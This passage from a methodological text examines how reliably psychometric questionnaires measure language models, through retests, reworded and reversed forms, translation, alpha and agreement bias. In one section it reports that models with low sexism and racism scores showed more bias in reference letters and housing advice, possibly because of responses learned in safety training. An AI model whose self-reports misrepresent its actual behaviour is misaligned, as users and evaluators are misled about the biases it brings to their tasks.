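The .915 is therefore evidence that a model's average answer to those 35 statements is reliable. It doesn't show that the answer to a single question, such as the importance of God, is reliable. A repeatable average may also reflect a general habit of responding. Plisiecki and colleagues found that a single dimension explained 47.1% of the variance between models in their questionnaire scores. This dimension was related partly to how readily models claimed inner experiences and partly to how socially desirable the statements were.

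### Comparing models with people

People do not repeat their answers perfectly either. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, analysed Twin-2K-500, a dataset of about 2,000 people who answered some of the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. After subtracting each item's average from the individual answers, they found that 61.2% of the remaining variance was stable across the two occasions, which corresponds to a retest correlation of about .612.

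We subtract the item averages because some items get higher answers from nearly everyone, which inflates the correlation. Suppose the item averages have a variance of 4 and people's deviations from them have a variance of 1, of which 0.61 is stable. Without the subtraction, the correlation across all answers would be 4.61/5, or 0.92, instead of 0.61, mostly because of differences between the items. Plisiecki and colleagues also removed these differences by standardizing the answers to each item.

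The human correlation of .612 and the models' .550 still measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that people are slightly more consistent than models. Over four weeks, people can change their minds, answer in a different mood or forget what they said before. A model retains nothing from the earlier conversation or the weeks in between, so retesting it after four weeks is equivalent to retesting it after four minutes, unless the provider has updated the system. The models' correlation mainly reflects random sampling of their answers, and a researcher can raise it by lowering the temperature.

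Two other studies compared models with people under different conditions, so their opposite results are compatible. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė repeated identical prompts and found that 23 of 31 models matched or exceeded a published human ICC of 0.78. Kovač and colleagues held different conversations with their personas before each questionnaire and found every model less stable than people.

The human test-retest figure is more useful as a limit on how well any simulation could predict individual answers. Ahn and colleagues found that a model with detailed personas explained 5.28% of the variance in people's deviations from the item averages, when at most 61.2% could be explained. Human inconsistency therefore accounts for only part of what the model missed.

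### Stability over time and within conversations

Early retests often found models unstable. In 2024 Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić reported "limited temporal stability" in the title of their study of personality tests. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that scores varied a great deal over repeated measurements. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes the evidence on reliability as mixed, with results depending on the trait, test format, prompt and model. The higher figures from 2026 mostly come from models playing detailed personas, so they do not show that models' default answers have become more stable.

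Tosato and colleagues also tested whether conversation history makes answers more consistent. They gave models 100 paraphrases of each question, either in separate conversations or with the earlier questions and answers still in the prompt. Keeping the history made answers more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones, though four models are too few to support a general rule about size.

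Reasoning before answering also increased variation, even in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. The researchers think this happens because a model produces a different justification in each run and so reaches different answers. An evaluator should therefore run the retest with the same reasoning setting as the main study.

Scores can also drift within a conversation. In the eating-disorder study, they rose in four of five models over nine exchanges on neutral topics, although they had barely varied between separate conversations. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the personas' scores on a self-report questionnaire hardly changed between the 6th and 18th turns (0.2 points or less on average). But observers' ratings of the most intense personas fell by 2.7 to 4 points on average, depending on the prompt format.

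## Changing the wording or the layout: parallel-form reliability

A retest can't detect error that comes from the prompt itself, so the next step is to compare how a model answers two or more versions, or forms, of the same question.

### Building the forms

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to reword the items of three questionnaires, on sexism, racism and morality. Two researchers, one with a background in psychology and the other a native English speaker, separately marked problems and then agreed on a final version of each item.

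Even careful rewording can change the meaning. "It can never be right to kill a human being" became "Taking a human life is always morally wrong", which is close to the original. But "Justice is the most important requirement for a society" became "For a good society, justice is essential". Someone who puts freedom first could reject the original and accept the new version, so different answers to the two are not clearly measurement error.

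Evaluators can reverse a list of options in two ways, which detect different habits:

| Layout | First option | Last option | Model that always answers 5 | Model that always picks the last option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1: strongly disagree | 5: strongly agree | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| List reversed, numbers keep their meaning | 5: strongly agree | 1: strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |
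| Numbers change their meaning | 1: strongly agree | 5: strongly disagree | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree |

Jung and colleagues kept the meaning of each number the same, so their test can detect a habit of picking the last option but not a habit of answering 5. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, changed what the numbers meant, so their test can detect both habits but can't distinguish them. An evaluator who uses both layouts can tell the habits apart. If the meaning of the numbers changes, the evaluator has to recode the answers before comparing them, here by subtracting each one from 6.

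Forms also need to produce usable answers, but that alone doesn't make them parallel. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) compared three instructions for the same questionnaire. Asking for the reply in JSON, a structured text format, reduced the share of replies their software could not match to an option from 1.99% to 1.17%. The comparison covered only discarded replies, so it doesn't show whether the three instructions lead to the same scores.

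The evaluator should run all the forms over the same period. Sha, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, tried two similar instructions but ran one in April 2026 and the other in June. They acknowledge that changes to the models between those dates could explain some of the difference in results.

### Combining the changes

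Researchers often change one feature of a prompt at a time. This can miss an interaction, where a change matters only in combination with another. Suppose a model answers 4 when the options are labeled with letters and run from disagree to agree. It still answers 4 if numbers replace the letters, or if the order is reversed. An evaluator who tested each change separately would conclude that neither matters, and would not find out if the model answered 2 when both were made together.

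Huang and colleagues tested every combination of five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of option label and two option orders, for a total of 2,500 configurations. Changing one feature at a time would have taken only 23. Each configuration gave five scores on the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire that measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism on a five-point scale.

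For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 77 of the 2,500 results were outliers. Huang and colleagues report that nearly all of them came from prompts with numerals as labels, a descending scale, and Arabic or Chinese text. Only 50 configurations have all three features, so at least 27 of the outliers must lack at least one. Even so, the features had a much larger effect together than their separate averages suggest, since none of them shifted an average score by more than 0.16 points on its own.

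Testing every combination is expensive, so an evaluator can test a random sample instead. A sample can miss a rare problem, though. If 50 of 2,500 combinations fail, a random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of containing none of them.

### Correlation and agreement

Like a retest correlation, the correlation between two forms is unaffected when every model's score shifts by the same amount. If three models score 2, 3 and 4 on one form and 3, 4 and 5 on the other, the correlation is 1, but exact agreement is 0 and the ICC is 0.6.

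The right measure depends on the claim. Either form works for ranking the three models, but which model is closest to a country's average answer can depend on the form. If that average is 4, the closest model is the highest scorer on one form and the middle scorer on the other.

Exact agreement also treats a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 1 to 5, and it can give a high score to a model that ignores the question. Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023) found in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* that some models changed their answers when the options were in a different order. Others passed this check, but only because they gave the same answer to most statements in the test. Evaluators should therefore also check that a model's answers differ between items.

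### Why researchers reached opposite verdicts

Huang and colleagues first published their study in 2023 and later revised it. It covers GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini-1.0-Pro and Llama-3.1-8B, all at temperature 0. These models are old, but the study is still useful because it shows how much the verdict on reliability depends on the criterion used.

They judged the reliability of GPT-3.5-Turbo satisfactory for three reasons. Its results clustered in one part of the range of possible scores, with only 3.08% outliers. They also compared the average score under each instruction, wording, language, label and order with the average under the alternatives, and only 7 of 135 comparisons showed a difference above 0.15 points. Finally, the model's scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 across configurations, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 across people.

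The spread across people is a lenient benchmark for the spread across prompts, because it includes real differences in personality, while variation between prompts that ask the same thing is error. A fairer benchmark would be how much one person's score changes when the questionnaire is reworded.

GPT-4-Turbo's scores had standard deviations of 0.72 to 0.87 across the configurations, about as large as the differences between people. Huang and colleagues still considered the model consistent because its scores were not spread evenly over the possible range. They considered Llama-3.1-8B less consistent, although its standard deviation was smaller than GPT-4-Turbo's on four of the five traits.

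The published means and standard deviations are enough to calculate a parallel-form ICC for the four models. For extraversion, the variance between the models' means is about 0.09, and the average variance across configurations is about 0.43. The ICC for one configuration is therefore 0.09/(0.09 + 0.43), or about 0.18. The ICCs for the other traits range from 0.03 for agreeableness to 0.31 for neuroticism. Four models are too few for precise estimates, and the ten languages add variation that a study in one language would avoid. Still, these figures suggest that a single configuration would be a poor basis for ranking the four models, even though GPT-3.5-Turbo's average scores were fairly steady.

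Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*. They judged the tests unreliable because different instructions and option orders produced statistically significant differences in scores. But a significance test assesses whether a difference could be due to chance, and with enough data even a tiny difference is significant. In Huang and colleagues' own data, reversing the scale changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's average on all five traits by 0.04 to 0.16 points, and every change was significant. These results would fail Gupta and colleagues' test, although the largest change exceeds a limit of 0.15 points by only about 0.01.

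Huang and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may also come from how each study summarized the answers. They averaged the answers, while Gupta and colleagues took the most likely answer from a set of 5 or 10. A small shift in probabilities can change which answer is most likely while barely changing the average.

In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 17 models on 693 questions from 39 questionnaires. They measured consistency as the share of individual answers that stayed the same. Even simple changes to the prompt made the models much worse at answering, and most models answered inconsistently when the researchers negated a statement.

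Requiring each item to get the same answer on both forms is a stricter criterion than requiring a stable average. If a model answers four items with 2, 4, 2 and 4 on one form and with 4, 2, 4 and 2 on the other, its average is 3 both times, although every answer has changed. This may not matter to an evaluator who uses only the average, but it should concern one who interprets individual items.

Huang and colleagues suggest that Song's and Shu's teams found instability because they tested smaller and less capable models. Size may explain part of the instability, but it also occurs in newer and larger models.

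### Rewording, reversed options and a human baseline

Jung and colleagues tested 17 models, from Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the 22-item Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, the eight-item Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale and the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They reworded the items, reversed the options and changed the end of the prompt from "Your answer:" to "Your answer?". They presented each item separately, used each model's default temperature and repeated every form with five random seeds.

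The table shows the share of answers that stayed the same, as the median across the 17 models with the lowest and highest model in brackets:

| Change | Sexism | Racism | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | 0.55 (0.41–0.74) | 0.62 (0.33–0.88) | 0.63 (0.41–0.85) |
| Reversed options | 0.76 (0.19–0.91) | 0.65 (0.00–0.90) | 0.59 (0.40–0.72) |
| Question mark for colon | 0.95 (0.80–1.00) | 0.95 (0.64–1.00) | 0.92 (0.61–0.97) |

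Jung and colleagues concluded that most models gave acceptably consistent answers when questions were reworded, but not when the answer options were reversed. On the sexism questionnaire, however, the typical model changed more of its answers after rewording than after reversal. This discrepancy arises because they judged the two changes by different standards.

To test rewording, the researchers had 144 Americans answer both versions of each questionnaire. A model passed if its consistency between versions was not unusually low compared with theirs. Most models passed, but on the racism scale, Gemma 3 1B and 4B failed with all five seeds, Llama 3.1 8B with three, and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychological experiments, with one.

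A human baseline is valuable because it allows for real differences in meaning between the two versions. However, the participants answered both versions in one session, so some may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make people look more consistent. Chance also has a large effect on a short questionnaire. Someone with a 60% probability of keeping each answer would keep three or fewer out of eight about 17% of the time. Such variation between people widens the range that counts as normal, so a model can fall within it and still be quite inconsistent.

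The researchers expected nearly all answers to stay the same when the options were reversed, since earlier studies found that reversal had little effect on people. Most models did badly by that standard, some very badly. Gemma 3 1B kept all of its answers on the racism scale when only the punctuation changed, but none when the options were reversed. A model would produce this pattern if it always picked the first option or always picked the last.

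Reversing the order of the answer options left only 27% to 40% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers unchanged, which fits the strong preference for the last option that Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues found in the same model.

Larger models also changed their answers after reversal. On the morality questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 72B kept 47% of its answers and the 7B version kept 45%. Size made a much bigger difference on the sexism questionnaire, where the 72B version kept 78% and the 7B version kept 19%.

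Some answers would change even if the form stayed the same. On the racism scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 70% of its answers after rewording, 70% after reversal and 64% after the punctuation change. A question mark is unlikely to matter more than a reversed list, so much of this variation probably comes from random sampling. To check, an evaluator needs the retest agreement for the unchanged prompt. If two runs of that prompt match only 65% of the time, 64% agreement between forms is not evidence that the form affected the answers.

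### Consistent answers and actual behaviour

Jung and colleagues also tested whether the scores predicted what the models did in ordinary tasks. To measure sexism, they had each model write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men, and compared how often the letters used stereotypical words. To measure racism, they asked for neighbourhood recommendations in ten American cities and compared the answers for white and Black users. For morality, they asked for advice on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which values the advice supported. GPT-4o's judgments matched human labels on 88 of 100 sampled answers.

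Scores on the different questionnaires correlated about as theory predicts. For example, the rank correlation between models' sexism and racism scores was 0.47. But the correlations between the questionnaires and the matching tasks were weakly positive at best. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models with lower questionnaire scores tended to show more bias in the tasks. Within several model families, the larger models had lower racism scores but favoured white users more in housing recommendations.

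Measurement error alone probably doesn't explain the negative correlations. As the formula for validity shows, low reliability moves a correlation towards zero but doesn't reverse its sign. Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about sensitive topics trigger responses learned in safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. If so, the low scores could be stable across every form of the questionnaire and still misrepresent how the model behaves.

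The comparison covers only 16 models and one task for each topic, and the tasks may also be sensitive to wording. A study that uses reference letters as a criterion should therefore test several versions of the request for a letter.

### Translation as a change of form

A translation can change an item's meaning along with its form, sometimes through a plain error. When Huang and colleagues translated their options into Korean, Google Translate turned "a little agree" into a phrase that means "hardly agree". They corrected it, but an unnoticed error like this would look like a difference between the model's Korean and English answers.

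An accurate translation can still change the construct, meaning the attitude or trait the item is supposed to measure. A word for "God" may refer to the god of one religion in one language and to deities in general in another. An item about loyalty to one's group may bring to mind family in one country and the nation in another. Survey researchers therefore check a translated questionnaire again in each population. A language model may also have learned different attitudes from texts in different languages.

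Sha and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven questionnaires in matched Chinese and English versions, repeating each one five times. In Chinese, the models tended to score higher on loyalty, authority and purity, and lower on fairness and agreeableness. A single correction for language would not remove these differences, because they go in both directions and vary between models.

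A classifier trained on answers in one language could still identify the model from its answers in the other, with up to 78% accuracy compared with 11% by chance. This is good evidence that some differences between models survive translation. It doesn't show that a given score means the same in both languages, and Sha and colleagues don't claim that it does.

Missing answers make the comparison harder. The researchers allowed models to reply that an item did not apply to an AI, and retried each unanswered item up to four times. After that, 17.2% of the English items and 9.5% of the Chinese ones still had no valid answer. For Kimi-K2, the figures were 34.1% and 6.5%. Because each score is the average of the answered items, the English and Chinese scores can be based on different items. Suppose a model answers four items with 5, 5, 1 and 1 in Chinese, for an average of 3. In English it gives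 the same answers to the first two and skips the rest, so its average is 5, although no answer has changed. Evaluators should also compare the scores on only the items the model answered in both languages.

An evaluator needs several wordings in each language to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the wording. Huang and colleagues translated all five versions of their items, and in their study the choice of paraphrase could matter more than the choice of language. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, no language differed from the average of the others by more than 0.14 points, while one English rewording and its translations lowered extraversion by 0.29 points.

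Even with several wordings, a consistent gap between languages could reflect the model's attitudes or a change in what the items measure. If bilingual people answer both versions alike, the items probably mean much the same to people, though a model may still process them differently. Without such evidence, reporting reliability separately for each language is safer than treating the translation as another parallel form.

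### What to report

Suppose an evaluator gives an item with a ten-point scale to five models, then rewords it, reverses the options and finally makes both changes together:

| Form | A | B | C | D | E | Average shift | Rank correlation | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | – | – | – |
| Reworded | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | +0.2 | 1.0 | 80% |
| Reversed | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | +1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
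| Both changes | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 40% |

Each of the three measures misses something. The average shift, which is the mean change from the original form, is only −0.2 points for the combined form because a 5-point rise for model A cancels a 5-point fall for model E. The mean absolute change ignores direction, so it counts both changes and comes to 2.2 points.

The evaluator should report these figures separately for each kind of change. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) gives separate ratings on personality tests for sensitivity to the prompt, the option order and paraphrasing. A single average would hide the difference between kinds of change when, for example, a model answers consistently after rewording but always picks the last option.

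Parallel-form correlations should be reported alongside the retest correlation for the original prompt. In the earlier example, the difference between the retest correlation of 0.86 and the parallel-form correlation of 0.57 is the share of the variance due to the models' reactions to particular wordings.

The report should also identify the worst variant, since users may write a similar prompt. Which variant is worst depends on the measure. In the table, reversing the options lowers exact agreement the most, while the combined change disrupts the ranking the most. The worst result also tends to get worse as the evaluator tries more variants, so a minimum from 2,500 configurations is not comparable with one from five, and the report should state how many were tested.

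## Comparing answers within a questionnaire: internal consistency and response bias

Internal consistency is the easiest kind of reliability evidence to collect, because an evaluator can estimate it by administering a questionnaire once, provided that several items ask about the same attitude or trait. But answers to those items can also agree for reasons unrelated to that attitude or trait.

### Alpha, split halves and omega

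The data for this analysis form a table with one column per item and one row per respondent. Cronbach's alpha compares the variance of the total score with the variances of the $k$ separate items:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{total}^2}\right)$$

Alpha is 0 if the items are unrelated, because the variance of the total then equals the sum of the item variances. If the items rise and fall together, the variance of the total is larger than that sum, and alpha moves towards 1.

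Rescaling every item to a variance of 1 gives standardized alpha, which depends only on the number of items and their mean correlation, $\bar{r}$:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

Ten items with a mean correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 3/3.7, or 0.81. Sixty items with a mean correlation of 0.07 give 0.82, so a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even when its items are barely related. If the mean correlation is negative, alpha is negative too.

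Split-half reliability, an older method, correlates the scores on two halves of the questionnaire, such as the odd and even items. Each half is less reliable than the full questionnaire because it is shorter, so the Spearman-Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, adjusts the correlation $r$ upwards. In the ten-item example, two halves of five items correlate at 0.68, and the adjustment brings this back to 0.81.

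McDonald's omega allows some items to measure the trait better than others. The analyst first fits a factor model, which estimates each item's loading, or its correlation with the trait that the items share. For standardized items with loadings $\lambda_i$,

$$\omega = \frac{(\sum \lambda_i)^2}{(\sum \lambda_i)^2 + \sum (1-\lambda_i^2)}$$

Four items with loadings of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 have an omega of 0.72 and an alpha of 0.66. When the loadings are equal, the two coefficients are the same.

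A high alpha does not prove that the items measure a single trait. Suppose five items about religion correlate at 0.6 with one another, as do five items about work, but the religion items are uncorrelated with the work items. The mean correlation over all 45 pairs is 0.27, which gives a respectable alpha of 0.78 even though the total score mixes two separate attitudes.

### Models, personas or runs as rows

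Like any reliability estimate, alpha depends on the object of measurement, which here is whatever each row of the table stands for: a model, a persona or a run. Suppose every answer is the sum of the row's trait level and an independent error with a variance of 1. For ten items:

| Rows | Variance of the trait across rows | Mean correlation between items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas played by one model | 4 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
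| Models in their default state | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Runs of one model with one prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With runs as rows, alpha is 0 because nothing lasting distinguishes one run from another, however steady the model's disposition may be. (If all ten items share a conversation, early answers can influence later ones, and alpha may then be above 0.)

The choice of rows also matters in surveys that compare countries. Two items may correlate across national averages but hardly at all across the people within each country, or the reverse. If an evaluator treats a model like a country and places it on an index built from national averages, the relevant alpha is the one computed with national averages as rows, not individual respondents.

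### The case for reliable scores

The best-known evidence that questionnaires can work on language models comes from a study that treats each persona as a separate respondent. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two questionnaires that measure the same five personality traits, the Big Five Inventory and the 300-item IPIP-NEO. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025.

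The researchers needed many different respondents from each model, so they combined 50 short biographies, five introductions to the item and five ways of presenting the answer options to create 1,250 simulated respondents per model. The biographies came from a dialogue dataset and contained lines such as "I like to remodel homes" and "My favorite holiday is Halloween". The researchers put each item in a separate prompt and recorded the answer option with the highest probability under the model.

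In the study, a scale counted as acceptably reliable only if alpha, omega and Guttman's lambda 6 all reached 0.70. Lambda 6 depends on how well the other items predict each item. For two 62-billion-parameter versions of Google's PaLM trained to follow instructions, all three coefficients averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. For the base model of the same size, which had no such training, alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. Base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 differed in the same way at every size.

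For GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires also correlated at 0.90 on average across the simulated respondents, but the averages for the Llama 2 base models were close to 0. These models are old now, but the design is still common. In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) similarly used short biographies with a 567-item clinical inventory and found alphas of around 0.8 for most models.

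The variance in these studies is between simulated respondents. An alpha of 0.95 for extraversion means that when a new biography or prompt makes a model answer one extraversion item differently, its answers to the others tend to change in the matching direction. This shows that the model can play different characters coherently, but it is not evidence that the model has its own level of extraversion or that the questionnaire can distinguish one model from another.

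The scores also mix differences between biographies with differences between prompts. Each biography appeared with 25 combinations of introduction and answer format, and a given combination stayed the same for every item. An answer format that made a model look more extraverted on every item would raise alpha as much as a difference in character would. Pairing each biography with many prompts was a useful check that the scores held up when the prompts varied, but alpha alone doesn't measure how much of the consistency comes from the biographies. Serapio-García and colleagues considered their simulated respondents too repetitive for a conventional factor analysis because they had reused the same biographies under different instructions.

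In an exploratory check, more than 72% of the items grouped with the trait they measure in people for GPT-4o and the largest PaLM model. The figure for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct was below 45%, although its reliability was in the top category, so its answers were consistent but often did not group by the five traits.

### Separating a trait from a response bias

A model can also produce consistent answers by favouring one end of the scale. If some models tend to agree with everything and others tend to disagree with everything, answers to any two statements will correlate across models, whatever the statements are about. Psychologists call a tendency like this a response bias.

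Questionnaires for people include reverse-keyed items to guard against this. Agreeing with a reverse-keyed item indicates a low level of the trait. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, while someone who agrees with everything will agree with both.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this logic to ask what distinguishes language models from one another. They tested 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 of them open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 proprietary, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude. Each model answered once in its default state, at temperature 0, with every item in a new conversation. The 29 instruments were scales or tasks that each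 measured one trait. Five covered the traits of the IPIP-NEO, and the other 24 measured risk-taking.

They describe the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + s_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait level, $b_i$ is the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is an error specific to that answer. The sign $s_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, so the trait shifts answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias shifts them in the same direction.

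Suppose a model has a neuroticism of 4 and a bias of +0.5 on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3. Ignoring the error, it answers forward items with 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 and reverse items with 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. An evaluator can recover both the trait and the bias from these averages. Half the difference between them is 1, so the trait is 1 point above the midpoint, at 4. Their mean is 3.5, which is 0.5 above the midpoint, so the bias is +0.5. With only forward items, the evaluator could not distinguish this model from one with a neuroticism of 4.5 and no bias.

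The same two averages, calculated for every model, show how much of the variation between models comes from bias. Let $F$ be a model's average answer to the forward items and $R$ its average answer to the reverse items, before any recoding. With enough items for the errors to average out,

$$F = \theta + b, \qquad R = 2m - \theta + b$$

If trait and bias are independent across models, with variances $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, then $F$ and $R$ each have a variance of $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$. Their covariance is $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$, because the trait enters them with opposite signs. Their correlation is therefore

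$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}$$

Adding 1 to both sides and dividing by 2 gives the share of the variance that is due to bias:

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

A correlation of −1 means that only the trait varies, and a correlation of +1 means that only the bias does.

The IPIP-NEO measures neuroticism with 33 forward and 27 reverse items. Among 20,993 people, the average answers to the two sets correlated at −0.82, which gives a bias share of (1 − 0.82)/2, or 9%. Among the 56 models, they correlated at +0.68, for a share of 84%. Models that agreed more with statements like "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with statements like "I keep my cool". Across all five traits, the bias share was 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people.

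### How far the bias result goes

Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every item in the questionnaire. A model that always answers 5 has a trait estimate at the midpoint and a bias of +2, so a few such models could produce much of the correlation. Excluding these five models lowers the correlation for neuroticism from 0.68 to 0.59 and the bias share from 84% to about 80%. The bias share then ranges from roughly 78% to 87% across the five traits, so the constant answers are not the main explanation.

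The formula also assumes, as Meyer and colleagues state explicitly, that trait and bias are independent. If they are correlated, the covariance of $F$ and $R$ doesn't change, so a positive correlation between $F$ and $R$ still means that bias varies more than the trait. But one average now varies more than the other, which pushes their correlation away from 0 and exaggerates the share of whichever source is larger. Suppose the bias has a variance of 3 and the trait a variance of 1, so the correct share for bias is 75%. If trait and bias correlate at 0.8, the formula gives 85%. An evaluator can avoid this error by replacing the correlation in the formula with the covariance divided by the average of the variances of $F$ and $R$, then adding 1 and halving as before. This gives 75% in the example whether or not trait and bias are correlated.

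It is harder to rule out that a model rejects both kinds of statement because of their content. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" both presuppose someone who can worry or stay calm. A model that answers as a machine without feelings might disagree with both, and the equation would count this as a bias towards disagreement. This is a real possibility, because Plisiecki and colleagues found that models differ in how readily they claim inner experiences. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that many items, such as "I like to go to parties", presuppose a body or a will.

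This can't be the whole explanation, because similar behaviour appeared in tasks that didn't involve an inner life. On some of the risk measures, models chose between two gambles labeled A and B. A cautious respondent would pick the safer gamble whatever its label, but many models tended to pick a particular label or position. These biases were larger on the risk measures than on the personality questionnaire. Models also often misread reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, but leaving those items out made almost no difference to the personality results.

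The average over 56 models is less informative about the strongest systems. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones on all five traits, but the difference was statistically significant only for agreeableness and neuroticism. The proprietary models' bias was as large as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as large on openness and extraversion. Because there were only ten proprietary models, the researchers did not draw conclusions about what distinguishes them from one another. Among the open models, bias declined only slightly with size, and not significantly for any trait. An evaluator comparing frontier models should therefore estimate the bias share for those models rather than use the 81–90% figure.

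Finally, a share of the variance between models leaves out anything that all the models have in common. Suppose every model has a neuroticism between 1.4 and 1.6, with a variance of 0.01, while the biases have a variance of 0.25. The bias share is then 0.25/0.26, or 96%, although every model is clearly low in neuroticism. In survey matching, for example, if all models leaned towards secular answers, they would all be closer to secular countries, but the bias share would not reflect this.

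These data show little sign of a strong shared trait. After the researchers removed the bias, the models clustered near the midpoint of the scale on all five traits. Questionnaires about values might give a different result, since the study covered only personality and risk.

### Two verdicts on one questionnaire

Serapio-García and colleagues found that the IPIP-NEO gave reliable scores, while Meyer and colleagues found that it mostly measured response bias. Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the first team compared simulated people within one model, while the second compared different models in their default state. A model can change its answers coherently when it plays a different character, even if its default answers differ from those of other models mainly in how readily it agrees with the questionnaire's statements.

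Meyer and colleagues argue that earlier reliability coefficients need to be re-examined in light of response bias. This criticism applies only weakly to the persona results on this questionnaire. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed, so a tendency to agree that varied from prompt to prompt would have lowered alpha and could not have produced coefficients above 0.90. The criticism applies much more strongly to questionnaires whose items are nearly all keyed in one direction.

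### What reverse-keyed items do to alpha

Before calculating alpha, the evaluator recodes the reverse-keyed items so that a high score always means more of the trait. Recoding also reverses the effect of agreement bias on those items. A model that agrees with everything scores high on the forward items and low on the recoded ones, which makes the two sets correlate negatively.

Suppose the trait accounts for 10% of the variance in single answers, the bias for 50% and error for 40%. Two items keyed in the same direction share both trait and bias, so they correlate at 0.6. Two items keyed in opposite directions correlate at 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 after reverse-scoring. Ten forward items have an alpha of 0.94. With five forward and five reverse items, the mean correlation is 0.04 and alpha is 0.32, although the models and their dispositions are the same.

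Meyer and colleagues found something close to this. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the mean correlation between items. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the items correlated at 0.61 on average and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the mean correlation was near 0, and alpha was −0.52 in one task. The relationship was much weaker for people, at −0.41. The models' pattern held under ten combinations of question format, option order and answer method, and for both smaller and larger models.

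A low alpha on a balanced questionnaire can understate how well the total score measures the trait. In the ten-item example, the five forward and five reverse items cancel the bias out of the total, leaving only the trait, with a variance of 0.1, and error, with a variance of 0.4/10, or 0.04. The reliability of the total is therefore 0.1/0.14, or 0.71, more than twice its alpha.

The evaluator can correct for this by pairing each forward item with a reverse one and averaging the recoded scores within each pair. The bias cancels inside the pairs, and the standard formula applied to the five pair scores gives the right answer:

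| Questionnaire | Method | Mean correlation | Alpha | Actual reliability for the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten forward items | Single items | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Five forward, five reverse | Single items | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Five forward, five reverse | Five pairs | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The questionnaire in the first row has the highest alpha but is the worst measure of the trait. Its total contains the full bias, so the trait makes up only 0.1 of a variance of 0.64.

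A model's apparent personality can also depend on which items an evaluator includes. For example, a model with a neuroticism of 3 and a bias of +1 answers 4 to every item, so its neuroticism score is 4 on the forward items alone and 2 on the recoded reverse items alone. Meyer and colleagues found large gaps like this in many models, and substantial ones even in Claude Opus and GPT-5.4.

Removing inconsistent items makes the problem worse. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.167 for the extraversion scale of the Big Five Inventory across 25 models. Using only the forward-keyed items raised alpha to 0.932, and the study used that shorter scale in its later analyses. But forward-keyed items alone can't separate extraversion from a tendency to agree, so the higher alpha may mean only that the bias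 is no longer visible.

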